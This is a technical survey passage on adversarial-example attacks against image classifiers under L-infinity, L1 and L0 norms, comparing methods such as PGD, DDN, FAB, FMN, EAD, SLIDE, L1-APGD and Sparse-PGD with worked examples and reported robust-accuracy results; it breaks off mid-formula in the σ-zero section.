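### Why descent on the L-infinity norm oscillates

The obvious L-infinity attack replaces ‖δ‖² in the L2 attack with the largest change to any single feature. The slope of ‖δ‖² in each feature is 2δ_i, so the L2 term shrinks every change in proportion to its size. The L-infinity norm has a nonzero slope only in the feature with the largest change, so it doesn't penalize the other changes until one of them becomes the largest.

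Take two features without a box constraint, and suppose that the target class catches up once δ₁ + δ₂ reaches 0.8. The smallest L-infinity perturbation is (0.4, 0.4). With c = 1 the objective is

max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|) + max(0.8 − δ₁ − δ₂, 0),

which does have its minimum at (0.4, 0.4). Now run gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 from (0.46, 0.42).

1. The changes add up to 0.88, so the label has already changed and the loss is zero. The norm has a slope in feature 1 only, and descent moves to (0.36, 0.42).
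2. The changes now add up to 0.78, so the loss is active again and pushes both features up by 0.1. The norm pulls feature 2 down by 0.1, because that is now the largest. Descent moves to (0.46, 0.42), where it began.

The cycle repeats forever. The best perturbation it finds has size 0.46, 15% above the minimum, even though the objective is convex and its lowest point is the right answer.

A smaller step reduces the oscillation, but descent then needs more steps, and that number grows with the number of features. If all 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image had nearly equal changes, lowering each change once through the norm term would take about 3,072 steps. Carlini and Wagner describe the same alternation between two changes near 0.5 and report that this version of the attack produced very poor results.

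### A penalty on every large change

Their repair replaces the norm with a threshold τ and penalises every feature for the amount by which its change exceeds τ:

c · f(x + δ) + the sum over all features of max(|δ_i| − τ, 0).

With τ at 0.4, both changes in (0.46, 0.42) exceed the threshold, so the penalty lowers them together. The attack starts with τ = 1 and solves the problem. If every change is below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and solves again from the previous solution. Otherwise it stops. It chooses c by starting very low and doubling it until the attack succeeds.

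In the two-feature example, τ falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.81 and so on. A solution still exists at 0.430 but not at 0.387, because two changes below 0.387 cannot add up to 0.8. The attack therefore returns a perturbation smaller than 0.430, at most 8% above the minimum. In general, if descent solved each problem perfectly, the factor of 0.9 would keep the result within about 11% of the minimum. On a network, descent may miss a solution, which ends the search early.

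### Sign steps under a fixed budget

PGD avoids the problem because it never minimises the norm. With a budget of 0.4 and a step of 0.1, it moves both features from 0 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, reaching the minimal perturbation in four steps. A search over budgets then converges on 0.4 from above and below.

An attack that minimizes the L-infinity norm penalizes only the largest change to any feature. If the attack limits the norm instead, each feature can change within its own interval, so PGD can clip each one separately, just as it can for a linear classifier.

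Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Step-size*, show that the sign step is equivalent to ordinary projected gradient ascent on the loss with a separate step size for each feature, set by that feature's current slope alone. They write that nobody knows whether this rule converges, even on well-behaved convex problems. They propose setting the step sizes from accumulated past slopes instead, aiming to restore a convergence guarantee. Convergence isn't in question for a linear score, because the signs of its slopes never change.

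Carlini and Wagner's own results allow a direct comparison. They ran an iterative sign attack, essentially PGD without a random start, and searched for the smallest budget at which it reached the target class. Both attacks succeeded on every image. The average L-infinity sizes were:

| Target class | MNIST, penalty attack | MNIST, sign steps | CIFAR-10, penalty attack | CIFAR-10, sign steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
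| Easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| Random | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Hardest | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.019 | 0.023 |

For the easiest target, which corresponds to an untargeted attack, the sign attack found perturbations about 15% smaller than the penalty attack's on CIFAR-10. This result contradicts the paper's claim that its attacks found smaller perturbations for every norm and dataset. The penalty attack found smaller perturbations for harder targets, but it took about ten times as long.

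### A remark from 2020

In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) consider only the L2 norm because, they say, gradient-based approaches generally do poorly at finding minimum L-infinity adversarial examples. They say this in one sentence while describing their setting and don't support it with an experiment or citation. David Wagner co-wrote both papers, and the remark fits what he and Carlini saw when they put the L-infinity norm into a penalty objective. The 2020 attack also adds c‖δ‖² to a loss, so substituting the L-infinity norm there would bring back the oscillation.

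The remark is too broad as a statement about gradient methods in general. The sign attack in the table is a gradient method, and it came close to or beat a purpose-built L-infinity attack. The difficulty comes from minimising the norm by descent rather than from the norm itself. Sitawarin and Wagner's loss would allow sign steps under a budget, followed by a search for the smallest budget that works.

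The table does leave one reading of the remark open, since both attacks could still be far from the true minimum.

### DDN: separate direction and length

Later minimum-norm attacks leave the norm out of the gradient. The four below date from 2018 to 2021, so their reported gains are measured against attacks from that period.

Rony and colleagues designed DDN (decoupled direction and norm), an L2 attack, to eliminate the constant c. On MNIST, the best c for the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, which is why searching for it takes so long. DDN instead keeps a radius ε, which starts at 1 and changes at each iteration.

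1. Take a step of length α along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, adding it to δ.
2. Multiply ε by 0.95 if the previous point had already changed the label, and by 1.05 if it had not.
3. Rescale δ to length exactly ε, then clip the pixels to their valid range.

The attack now uses the gradient only to set the direction and the label to set the length. Once the direction has settled, the radius alternates across the boundary, and each pair of moves multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so it slowly shrinks. The factor is 0.95 because 100 successive cuts take the radius from 1 to about 0.006, small enough to reach an image in which one pixel differs by a single grey level.

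DDN's average perturbation on MNIST was 1.456 with 100 gradient computations, compared with 1.396 for the Carlini and Wagner attack with about 54,000. On CIFAR-10, DDN's average was slightly smaller, at 0.150 against 0.154. On ImageNet, it was 0.383 against 0.469, and DDN took under 10 minutes for 1,000 images, compared with over 35 hours for the Carlini and Wagner attack. Rony and colleagues offer no proof that DDN converges.

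The rescaling step suits L2 but works poorly for other norms. Suppose δ is (0.5, 0.1) and the L-infinity budget is 0.4. Rescaling gives (0.4, 0.08), which shrinks the second component even though it was already within the limit. The projection gives (0.4, 0.1).

### FAB: project onto a linearised boundary

FAB, the attack by Croce and Hein, averages two projections onto the linearised boundary. The next point is

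(1 − a) × (projection of the current point) + a × (projection of the original input).

The weight a is the current point's distance to the flat boundary divided by the sum of the current point's and the original input's distances to it, capped at 0.1 in most experiments. When the current point is close to the boundary, a is small and the attack stays where its linear approximation is reliable. The attack also overshoots slightly to cross the boundary, by 5% in most experiments. After each success, it steps a tenth of the way back to the original input. In the two-feature example, the first projection already lands on (0.4, 0.4).

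Croce and Hein compared FAB with PGD under L-infinity by measuring accuracy under each attack, averaged over several networks and perturbation budgets. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 together, with 100 restarts for each attack, accuracy was 45.5% under FAB and 46.1% under PGD. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, PGD was stronger, with accuracy of 26.9% compared with 27.8% under FAB. A single run of FAB gives the accuracy at every budget, while PGD needs a separate run for each.

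Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change FAB's output. This rescaling changes no predicted label, so the minimal perturbation stays the same, but it can make PGD fail. On one defended CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy loss was 90.2% at a budget of 8/255. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, it was 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step. Accuracy under FAB was 0.3% on the original network. The norm and the budget were the same throughout, so here PGD failed because of its loss and step size. The proof does not cover convergence, and Croce and Hein describe attacks as heuristics for an NP-hard problem, which no known algorithm solves efficiently in every case.

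### FMN: an adaptive budget

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends the moving radius to L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. Its attack, FMN, adjusts the budget ε before every gradient step.

- Until the first success, ε is the current size of δ plus the first-order distance to the boundary, which is the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient.
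- After that, ε shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ when the current point has changed the label and grows by 1 + γ when it has not. After a success it may not exceed the size of the best perturbation so far. The rate γ falls towards zero during the run, which damps the swings.

The attack then takes a gradient step that lowers the margin, projects δ onto the ball of size ε and clips the pixels. Unlike DDN, it leaves perturbations already inside the ball unchanged. In the two-feature example, the margin starts at 0.8 and the dual norm of its gradient is 2, so the first budget is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4.

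FMN scales the gradient to an L2 length of 1 instead of taking its signs. A step of that length, spread evenly over 3,072 features, changes each feature by only 0.018. Pintor and colleagues therefore start the L-infinity attack with steps of length 10 to 1,000. Steps that long push most features past the limit, and the projection brings those features back to it, so the result is close to a sign step.

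The FMN paper compared FMN under L-infinity with FAB and with BB, an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary. When the attacks were tuned separately for each image, FMN's median perturbation was the smallest or joint smallest on five of seven networks, and within 3% of its best rival's on all seven. The differences grew when each attack used one setting for a whole dataset. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the medians were then 0.034 for FMN, 0.038 for FAB and 0.044 for BB, and FMN took less than half as long per query as either. On two ImageNet networks, with perturbations limited to 0.0004, FMN succeeded on 55.2% of images and PGD on 51.0% for one network, and both succeeded on 49.0% for the other.

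Under L-infinity, FMN's advantage is mostly that it is faster and easier to tune. Pintor and colleagues say that it only rivals other attacks under L2 and L-infinity, especially on robust networks, where gradients can be noisy. They expect it to reach a good local optimum if the steps become small enough and the run is long enough, which they support with experiments but do not prove.

Later versions change the gradient step but keep an adaptive budget. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) tunes the loss, the optimiser and the step schedule, but does not change the budget rule because that rule adjusts only one number. *HO-FMN* (2024) starts the attack with no limit on the perturbation, so the first steps can explore freely.

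### PDPGD: a proximal step for the norm

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, return to the penalty objective but handle its two terms differently. The classification loss gets an ordinary gradient step, which produces a point v. The norm gets a proximal step, which replaces v with the point u that minimises

λ‖u‖ + ½ × (the squared L2 distance from u to v).

Here λ is the weight on the norm times the step size. Under L-infinity, this problem has an exact solution that takes little computation. It lowers the largest changes to a common level, reducing them by λ in total. If all the changes add up to less than λ, they all become zero. At (0.46, 0.42), with λ = 0.1, the solution is (0.39, 0.39). Plain descent took the whole 0.1 from feature 1 and went to (0.36, 0.42).

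The attack also adjusts the balance between the two terms as it runs. It raises the weight on the classification loss while the label is unchanged and lowers it once the label changes, so a single run replaces the Carlini and Wagner search over c. Matyasko and Chau treat this as a game in which one player picks the perturbation and the other picks the weight. They report that the attack outperformed the leading attacks of the time under all four norms on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet.

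They also cite convergence rates for norms with corners. After T steps, the error of plain descent shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and that of proximal descent in proportion to 1/T. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps with plain descent and 100 with proximal descent. The faster rate requires a convex objective, a smooth classification loss, and a fixed weight between the terms. PDPGD uses a smooth logistic loss, but it changes the weight throughout the run, and a network's loss is not a convex function of its input. The rates therefore explain why the proximal step is the better way to shrink an L-infinity norm, but they don't guarantee that the attack reaches the smallest perturbation.

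## L1 perturbations, the pixel range and a misleading MNIST result

On a linear classifier without a box constraint, the smallest L1 perturbation changes only the feature with the largest weight. An attack that applies this rule at every step on a network makes slow progress and soon pushes pixels to the limit of their range. L1 attacks up to 2021 only partly solved these problems, and several networks looked more robust under L1 than they were.

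### Why the steepest L1 step is slow

PGD moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest per unit of the chosen norm. Under L1, that direction changes only the feature with the largest slope.

Suppose an input has 100 features and no box constraint, and the L1 budget is 5. Moving any one feature by t lowers the margin by t − 5t², so every feature starts with the same slope and has less effect the further it moves. The best perturbation within the budget moves all 100 features by 0.05 and lowers the margin by 3.75. The steepest L1 step moves one feature per iteration, so with steps of length 0.05 it takes 100 iterations to reach that perturbation, while a step of length 5 that moves every feature equally reaches it in one iteration.

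Each steepest L1 step changes one feature, so 100 steps can change at most 100 of the 3,072 features in a CIFAR-10 image. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared this step with steps that change several features at once. They ran each attack for up to 1,000 steps on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. With a suitable number of features per step, the attack that changed several at once raised the loss far more.

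The pixel range causes a separate problem. No feature can change by more than 1, and many can change by much less, so an attack has to change at least 12 features to use the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12. As on a linear classifier, the attack gets stuck once the feature with the largest slope reaches the end of its range, because clipping undoes every further step.

### EAD: a penalty that removes small changes

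One early remedy avoids the steepest step altogether. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an L1 term to the Carlini and Wagner L2 objective:

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

Statisticians call this mix of L1 and squared L2 penalties an elastic net. Setting β = 0 gives the original L2 attack. The slope of the squared L2 term shrinks toward zero as a change gets smaller, so it leaves many tiny changes in place. The slope of the L1 term is as steep for tiny changes as for large ones, so it can remove tiny changes completely.

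Plain gradient descent handles the corner of the L1 term badly, so EAD treats that term separately. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Take a gradient step on the other two terms.
2. Restore any feature that now differs from its original value by β or less.
3. Reduce every other change by β and clip the feature to its valid range.

With β = 0.1, for example, changes of (0.35, −0.08, 0.12) become (0.25, 0, 0.02). This is the L1 version of the proximal step that PDPGD uses. Clipping does no harm here because the penalty, unlike a fixed L1 budget, applies to each feature separately.

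Chen and colleagues also tried keeping Carlini and Wagner's tanh variable and using gradient descent on the full objective. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 barely changed the average L1 size, from 22.5 to 22.3. With the shrinkage step, the same increase in β reduced the average L1 size from 22.6 to 13.6 but raised the average L2 size from 1.95 to 2.40, because the remaining changes were fewer and larger.

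The table gives the average L1 size of the perturbations from attacks aimed at a random wrong class. EAD used β = 0.001 here and kept the successful example with the smallest L1 perturbation.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 22.5 | 13.6 | 232 |
| Iterative gradient attack, L1 | 32.9 | 17.5 | 526 |
| EAD | 14.1 | 6.1 | 41 |

The iterative attack was a weak baseline. It moved every feature in proportion to its slope, which spreads an L1 perturbation thinly. It took only 10 steps per budget, while EAD took 1,000 for each of nine values of c, and on ImageNet it succeeded on only 77% of its attempts. The Carlini and Wagner attack ran for as many iterations as EAD but minimised a different norm.

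### SLIDE: moving a chosen share of the features

EAD's thousands of iterations make it too slow for adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples for every batch of images. Tramèr and Boneh designed SLIDE (sparse L1 descent) as a cheaper alternative. It is a form of PGD with a different step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Ignore any feature that is already at the end of its range and whose slope points outwards.
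3. Keep a chosen share of the features, those with the largest slopes.
4. Move each of these by the same amount, in the direction of its sign.
5. Project the perturbation back onto the L1 ball.

If each step changes 1% of the features, it changes about 31 in a CIFAR-10 image. At an L1 budget of about 7.8, a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks had 19.4% accuracy under SLIDE and 17.6% under EAD. A network trained against L1 attacks had 66.6% accuracy under both. SLIDE was therefore nearly as strong as EAD, although it ran for only 100 steps with 20 restarts.

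SLIDE accounts for features that are already stuck at the end of their range, but not for those that reach it during a step. It also projects onto the L1 ball and the pixel range separately, which can leave much of the perturbation budget unused.

### Projecting onto the ball and the box together

A valid perturbation must stay within both the L1 ball and the box of allowed pixel values. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that earlier L1 versions of PGD did not project correctly onto the intersection of the two. They projected onto the ball and then clipped to the box, which gives a valid point but not always the nearest one.

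Suppose feature 1 starts at 0.9 and feature 2 at 0.5, with an L1 budget of 0.4. Values can't exceed 1, so feature 1 can rise by at most 0.1 and feature 2 by at most 0.5. A gradient step raises them by 0.6 and 0.4.

| Method | Resulting changes | L1 size | L2 distance from the unprojected point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, then box | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.583 |
| Box, then ball | (0.05, 0.35) | 0.4 | 0.552 |
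| Exact projection | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.510 |

Projecting onto the ball first subtracts 0.3 from both changes, leaving (0.3, 0.1). Clipping then reduces the change in feature 1 to 0.1, which leaves half the budget unused. Clipping first uses the whole budget in this example, but it unnecessarily moves feature 1 back from the end of its range.

The exact projection needs one number, λ, which acts as a price per unit of budget. If the step has moved feature i by v_i and the feature has room r_i in that direction, its projected change is

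the smaller of v_i − λ and r_i, or zero if v_i is below λ.

If clipping alone brings the point within the budget, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is the value that makes the changes add up to ε. In the example, λ is 0.1. Feature 1 changes by only 0.1, because 0.6 − 0.1 is more than its room, and feature 2 changes by 0.3.

The projection minimises the sum of squared differences between the v_i and the projected changes, and only the budget links the features. Adding a multiplier λ for the budget therefore lets each feature be solved separately, which gives the formula. To find λ, the algorithm sorts the values v_i and v_i − r_i, the only values of λ at which the total projected change has a change in slope, and goes through them in order. The running time grows as d log d for d features, as it does for projection onto the L1 ball alone.

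Croce and Hein prove that projecting onto the ball and then clipping never gives a larger L1 perturbation than the exact projection, and often gives a smaller one. They also simulated attack steps on random inputs. When a step moved fewer than about 50 features, projecting and then clipping put the result deep inside the L1 ball, while the exact projection kept it on the surface. SLIDE moves 31 features per step, so it is affected. On two CIFAR-10 networks, switching to the exact projection strengthened almost every attack they tried, including SLIDE.

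### How many features to move

The pixel range also changes the steepest step, which moves a single feature only when there is no pixel range. With a range, as on a linear classifier with a box constraint, the best step takes features in order of slope, steepest first, and moves each to its limit until the budget runs out. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a feature can move by one half on average, so a budget of 12 should cover roughly 24 features. Croce and Hein calculate an expected count of 24.7 for an input about the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

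Twenty-five features per step is still few when the attack has 100 iterations and over 3,000 features to explore. Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, therefore starts with many features and reduces the number as it runs. Each step has the same form as SLIDE's and moves the selected features by equal amounts. The rule for an input with d features is as follows.

- The first steps move d/5 features, or about 614 for a CIFAR-10 image.
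- After every 4% of the iterations, the attack counts the features changed in its best point so far and divides by 1.5. The next steps move that many features.
- The step length starts at ε. If the number of features has fallen by 5% or less since the last check, the attack divides the length by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. If the number has fallen by more, the attack resets the length to ε and continues from its best point.

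For example, if the best point so far changes 600 features, the next steps move 400, and once it changes 37, they move about 25. The rule doesn't fix the final number, but in Croce and Hein's tests it ended up near 2ε on average, about what the theory predicts for the steepest step.

The attack also starts in a larger ball than the one under test, spending 30% of its iterations at radius 3ε, 30% at 2ε, and the rest at ε. Each time the radius shrinks, the attack projects its result onto the smaller set. Points with high loss tend to lie on low-dimensional faces of the allowed set, which are hard to reach directly but lie inside the larger balls.

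Adapting the number of features matters because no fixed share of features suits every network. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE with five shares, from 0.1% to 10%, on 12 CIFAR-10 networks. The default of 1% worked best on eight networks, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. Going from 1% to 3% lowered one network's measured accuracy from 53.8% to 51.8% but raised another's from 32.3% to 45.2%. L1-APGD beat the best of the five settings on 11 of the 12 networks.

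### Robust accuracy under the old and new attacks

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at an L1 budget of 12. The table gives the percentage of images that were still classified correctly by each network, for four of the networks, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. Each attack ran for 100 iterations, except EAD, which ran for 900.

| Network trained against | EAD | SLIDE | BB | FAB | L1-APGD |
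|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 62.4 | 67.5 | 61.3 |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 51.8 | 53.8 | 52.1 | 61.8 | 50.4 |
| L2 | 37.7 | 32.3 | 35.2 | 37.0 | 27.1 |
| L-infinity | 14.5 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 20.9 | 8.0 |

L1-APGD was the strongest attack on 11 of the 12 networks, and on six of those it beat the next best by more than 4 percentage points. The gains were smallest on networks whose training included L1 examples. L1-APGD took 27 seconds on 1,000 images, SLIDE about 25, EAD 105 and BB 149, so speed does not explain the differences.

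The exception was a network whose defence masks gradients. It kept 41.4% accuracy under L1-APGD but only 20.2% under Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Croce and Hein therefore combined two versions of L1-APGD with FAB and Square Attack in an ensemble called L1-AutoAttack.

The ensemble sharply lowered some published accuracies. One network fell from a reported 59.6% to 7.6%, and another from 81.2% to 15.1%, although Croce and Hein retrained the second because the original was unavailable. Three networks trained against several norms had reported accuracies of 53% to 55% and scored 46.5% to 51.9% under the ensemble.

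The ensemble also missed some adversarial examples. On four of the 12 networks, five older attacks together lowered accuracy by up to 0.7 points more than the ensemble did, but they used more than twice the computation.

Training on examples from a weak attack also causes problems. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network on 10-step SLIDE examples that moved 1% of the features at each step. The network stayed robust to SLIDE throughout, but partway through training its accuracy under L1-APGD fell close to zero. They suspect that SLIDE's examples all changed similar numbers of features, so training never covered the rest of the allowed set. Tramèr and Boneh had run into the same problem and randomly varied the share of features moved per step. Training with 10-step L1-APGD avoided the problem and produced a network with about 60% robust accuracy, roughly 8 points above the best earlier one.

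### How far L1 evaluation still lags

In 2021, Croce and Hein wrote that L1, unlike L2 and L-infinity, had no established form of PGD. L1-APGD gives evaluators one, but accuracy at a single budget still measures robustness only partially. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that an attack may do well at one budget and poorly at another, and that comparisons often use different models, implementations and amounts of computation.

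Croce and Hein's own results show that the gap between two attacks can depend on the budget. In longer runs on one L2-trained network, SLIDE beat EAD by 4.5 percentage points at a budget of 12 but by 0.1 points at a budget of 8.

The size of the remaining lag is uncertain. The gaps of several points in the table are between attacks that existed in 2021, so they show how far older attacks fell behind L1-APGD but not how far L1-APGD's perturbations are from minimal.

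### An MNIST network that only seemed robust

L1-APGD improves the way an attack uses the gradient, which helps only if the gradient is informative. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on PGD examples in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3. They reported that it stayed more than 89% accurate under the strongest attacks they tried. Their result was about L-infinity, but networks of this kind also looked robust in L1 and L2 when tested with gradient attacks.

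Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found otherwise. The L2 and L0 perturbations that fooled the network were as small as those that fooled undefended networks. Some of their attacks used only the predicted label, so masked gradients could not mislead them:

- The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and makes random moves that bring it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label.
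- The Pointwise Attack turns random pixels black or white until the label changes. It then restores pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the label wrong, until it can restore no more.

The Pointwise Attack aims for a small L0 count, but its perturbations can also be measured in L1. Tramèr and Boneh used it to test L1 robustness with a budget of 10, and used the Boundary Attack to test L2 robustness with a budget of 2. They trained their own network with the architecture and L-infinity budget of Mądry and colleagues. The gradient attacks SLIDE and PGD used 100 steps and 40 restarts. The table gives percentage accuracy on 1,000 test digits.

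| Attack | Information used | Undefended network | L-infinity-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: SLIDE | gradient | 13.0 | 66.9 |
| L1: Pointwise | label only | 72.1 | 15.0 |
| L1: strongest attack for each digit | both | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| L2: PGD | gradient | 11.0 | 78.1 |
| L2: Carlini and Wagner | gradient | 10.4 | 78.4 |
| L2: Boundary | label only | 31.0 | 14.0 |
| L2: strongest attack for each digit | both | 8.5 | 11.3 |

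The gradient attacks were much stronger than the label-only ones on the undefended network, but weaker on the L-infinity-trained network. When SLIDE was the only attack used, L-infinity training appeared to raise L1 accuracy from 13% to 67%, but the two networks were almost equally weak against all the attacks combined. On 54.8% of the digits, SLIDE failed but another attack found a perturbation within the same budget.

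Relying on PGD would also have ranked two defences in the wrong order. Under PGD, the network trained against L-infinity perturbations kept 78.1% accuracy and the one trained against L2 perturbations kept 74.7%. Under the strongest attack for each digit, the L-infinity-trained network kept only 11.3%, while the L2-trained network kept 71.8%.

### Thresholds in the first layer

Tramèr and Boneh trace the failure to the network's first layer. Most of its filters had very small weights, but three had a single large weight each, so they responded to one pixel at a time and only above a threshold. In one of the networks trained by Mądry's group, the three filters were approximately

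0.6 · max(x − 0.3, 0), 1.34 · max(x − 0.3, 0) and 0.86 · max(x − 0.7, 0),

where x is the pixel's value. If an attack raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.25, all three outputs stay at zero. At 1, they are about 0.42, 0.94 and 0.26.

Most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or white. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, black pixels stay between 0 and 0.3 and white ones between 0.7 and 1, so hardly any pixel crosses a threshold. The loss over the allowed set is rather flat but smooth, and PGD can follow its gradient.

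An L1 budget of 10 is enough to turn ten black pixels white, and an L2 budget of 2 is enough for four, so both can cross the thresholds. But at the starting image, the large-weight filters have zero slope at every black pixel, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels would have a large effect once they passed 0.3. Random starts may not help either, because an L1 budget of 10 spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image changes each by about 0.013, and an L2 budget of 2 changes each by about 0.07. The Pointwise Attack avoids this problem because it sets pixels directly to black or white.

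An earlier explanation was that L-infinity training makes gradients very small. Tramèr and Boneh object that this would not explain why gradient attacks work well under L-infinity. The gradient's length also shouldn't much affect attacks that rescale it, such as SLIDE and L2 PGD.

The evidence for thresholding is good but indirect. Tramèr and Boneh inspected the filters and plotted the loss around two digits, where it rose in sharp steps in directions that the gradient attacks had missed. They did not remove the thresholds to see whether the gradient attacks became effective. Schott and colleagues add some support by reporting that simply rounding pixels to a few values gives similar L-infinity robustness on MNIST. We would expect this if the defence worked mostly by ignoring small changes to black and white pixels.

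Tramèr and Boneh trained two MNIST networks on L1, L2 and L-infinity examples together, and both still learned thresholds. One had 66.3% accuracy under SLIDE and 68.6% under the Pointwise Attack, but only 53.9% when an image had to be classified correctly under both of these attacks and EAD. Training against L1 or L2 alone seems to have produced real robustness, although thresholds would have given a lower training loss.

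The reversal did not appear on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. The gradient-based attack, SLIDE, was still stronger there. It reduced the L-infinity-trained network's accuracy to 19.4%, compared with 52.7% under the Pointwise Attack.

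## L0 perturbations, where the attack must choose which pixels to change

An L0 attack has to choose which features to change, but the gradient describes only what happens when each feature moves slightly.

### Why the gradient gives little help

The count of changed features has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an attack can't minimize it directly by gradient descent. For example, reducing the change to a feature from 0.2 to 0.19 leaves the count the same. The count falls by one only when the feature returns exactly to its original value.

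Choosing the features is also a combinatorial problem. A 28 × 28 MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. The allowed perturbations don't form a convex set. If only one feature may change, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), changes two features. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, note that finding the smallest L0 perturbation is NP-hard.

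For a linear classifier, ranking the features by the fall each can produce gives the exact minimum. On a network, features can interact. Take four black pixels, a to d, which an attack can raise from 0 to 1, and the margin

1 − 0.6a − 0.3b − 1.2 · max(c + d − 1, 0).

The last term is a single ReLU. Raising both c and d to 1 brings the margin to −0.2, so changing two pixels is enough. But the slopes for c and d are zero at the start, so an attack that picks the pixels with the steepest slopes raises a and b. That leaves a margin of 0.1, and neither of the remaining pixels lowers it on its own.

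### Pixels and colour channels

A colour pixel has three features, its red, green and blue values, so a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 features. Papers differ on which they count. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, count a pixel as changed if any of its features changes, while Cinà, Villani and colleagues count each feature separately.

Whether the budget counts pixels or individual channel values makes a large difference. A budget of 24 pixels allows up to 72 changed values, because each pixel has three channels. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran the same attack with both kinds of budget on a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 perturbations. The network misclassified 81.0% of the images when the attack could change 24 pixels, and 38.3% when it could change 24 values.

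### One feature can be enough without a pixel range

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, conclude that every linear classifier fails once an attacker can set one feature to any value. They put the error at one half, the same as guessing. Under their worst-case definition it should be higher, because the attacker can make every prediction wrong if at least one weight is nonzero.

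Much the same happens to a ReLU network, whose scores are piecewise linear. As one feature grows without limit, the margin passes its last change of slope and then rises or falls at a constant rate. If it falls, a large enough change to that feature changes the label. The attacker can try every feature in both directions, and typically needs to change very few of them.

Not every piecewise-linear classifier fails completely against such an attacker, although Delgosha and colleagues, citing earlier work, state that they all do. Their own robust classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, drops the k largest and k smallest products, and adds up the rest. This total is piecewise linear, and k altered features can change it only by a limited amount. A ReLU network can also clip its inputs, which restores a limited range.

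Image attacks normally keep the box constraint, so a black pixel can increase only to 1, and the minimum number of changed pixels depends on the image and the network.

### Carlini and Wagner: repeat the L2 attack and freeze features

The L0 attack of Carlini and Wagner uses their L2 attack to decide which features it can do without.

1. Run the L2 attack on the features that may still change.
2. Multiply each feature's change by the slope of the loss at the adversarial example.
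3. Freeze the feature with the smallest product at its original value.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and return the last success.

The product of a feature's change and its slope estimates how much that change contributes. If the changes are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 and the slopes are 1, 3 and 0.2, the products are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.08. The attack freezes the third feature because its product is the smallest, even though its change is four times as large as the second's.

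This turns a choice among sets into a series of smooth problems, but each round needs another L2 attack. The L0 attack is also greedy because it never unfreezes a feature, even if a later round shows that it would have been useful. In the four-pixel example, the L2 attack fails in the first round unless a random start makes c + d greater than 1.

### PGD with a limit on the count

PGD₀, the L0 version of PGD, takes a gradient step, keeps the k largest changes and resets every other feature to its original value. This projection is easy to compute, but it makes it hard for the attack to switch which features it changes. Suppose k is 1, feature 1 has already moved by 0.6, and one step can move a feature by at most 0.1. Even if feature 2 would be the better choice, each step moves it by at most 0.1, and the projection resets it to 0 because feature 1 has changed more. Zhong and Liu therefore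 describe PGD₀ as very likely to get trapped in a local maximum of the loss.

Their own attack, Sparse-PGD, stores the choice of pixels separately from their new values. Each pixel has a score, and only the k pixels with the highest scores change. At every iteration the attack makes two updates:

- The new pixel values take a sign step, as in L-infinity PGD, with the pixel range as the only limit.
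- The scores take a gradient step. The slope for a pixel's score is the slope of the loss times the change stored for that pixel, times a factor from the function that squashes the scores into a range of 0 to 1.

A pixel outside the chosen set keeps its score from one iteration to the next, so it can gradually overtake a pixel inside the set. The selection step has no usable derivative, so the attack leaves it out when computing gradients. If the attack is failing and the chosen set stays the same for three iterations, the attack draws new random scores.

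Sparse-PGD comes in two versions. One updates only the selected pixels' values, which refines the current set. The other updates every pixel's stored value, so a pixel that enters the set later already has a useful colour. Zhong and Liu found the two complement each other and run both.

### σ-zero: a smooth count and a threshold

σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack, so it needs no budget in advance. It replaces the count with the sum of

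δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

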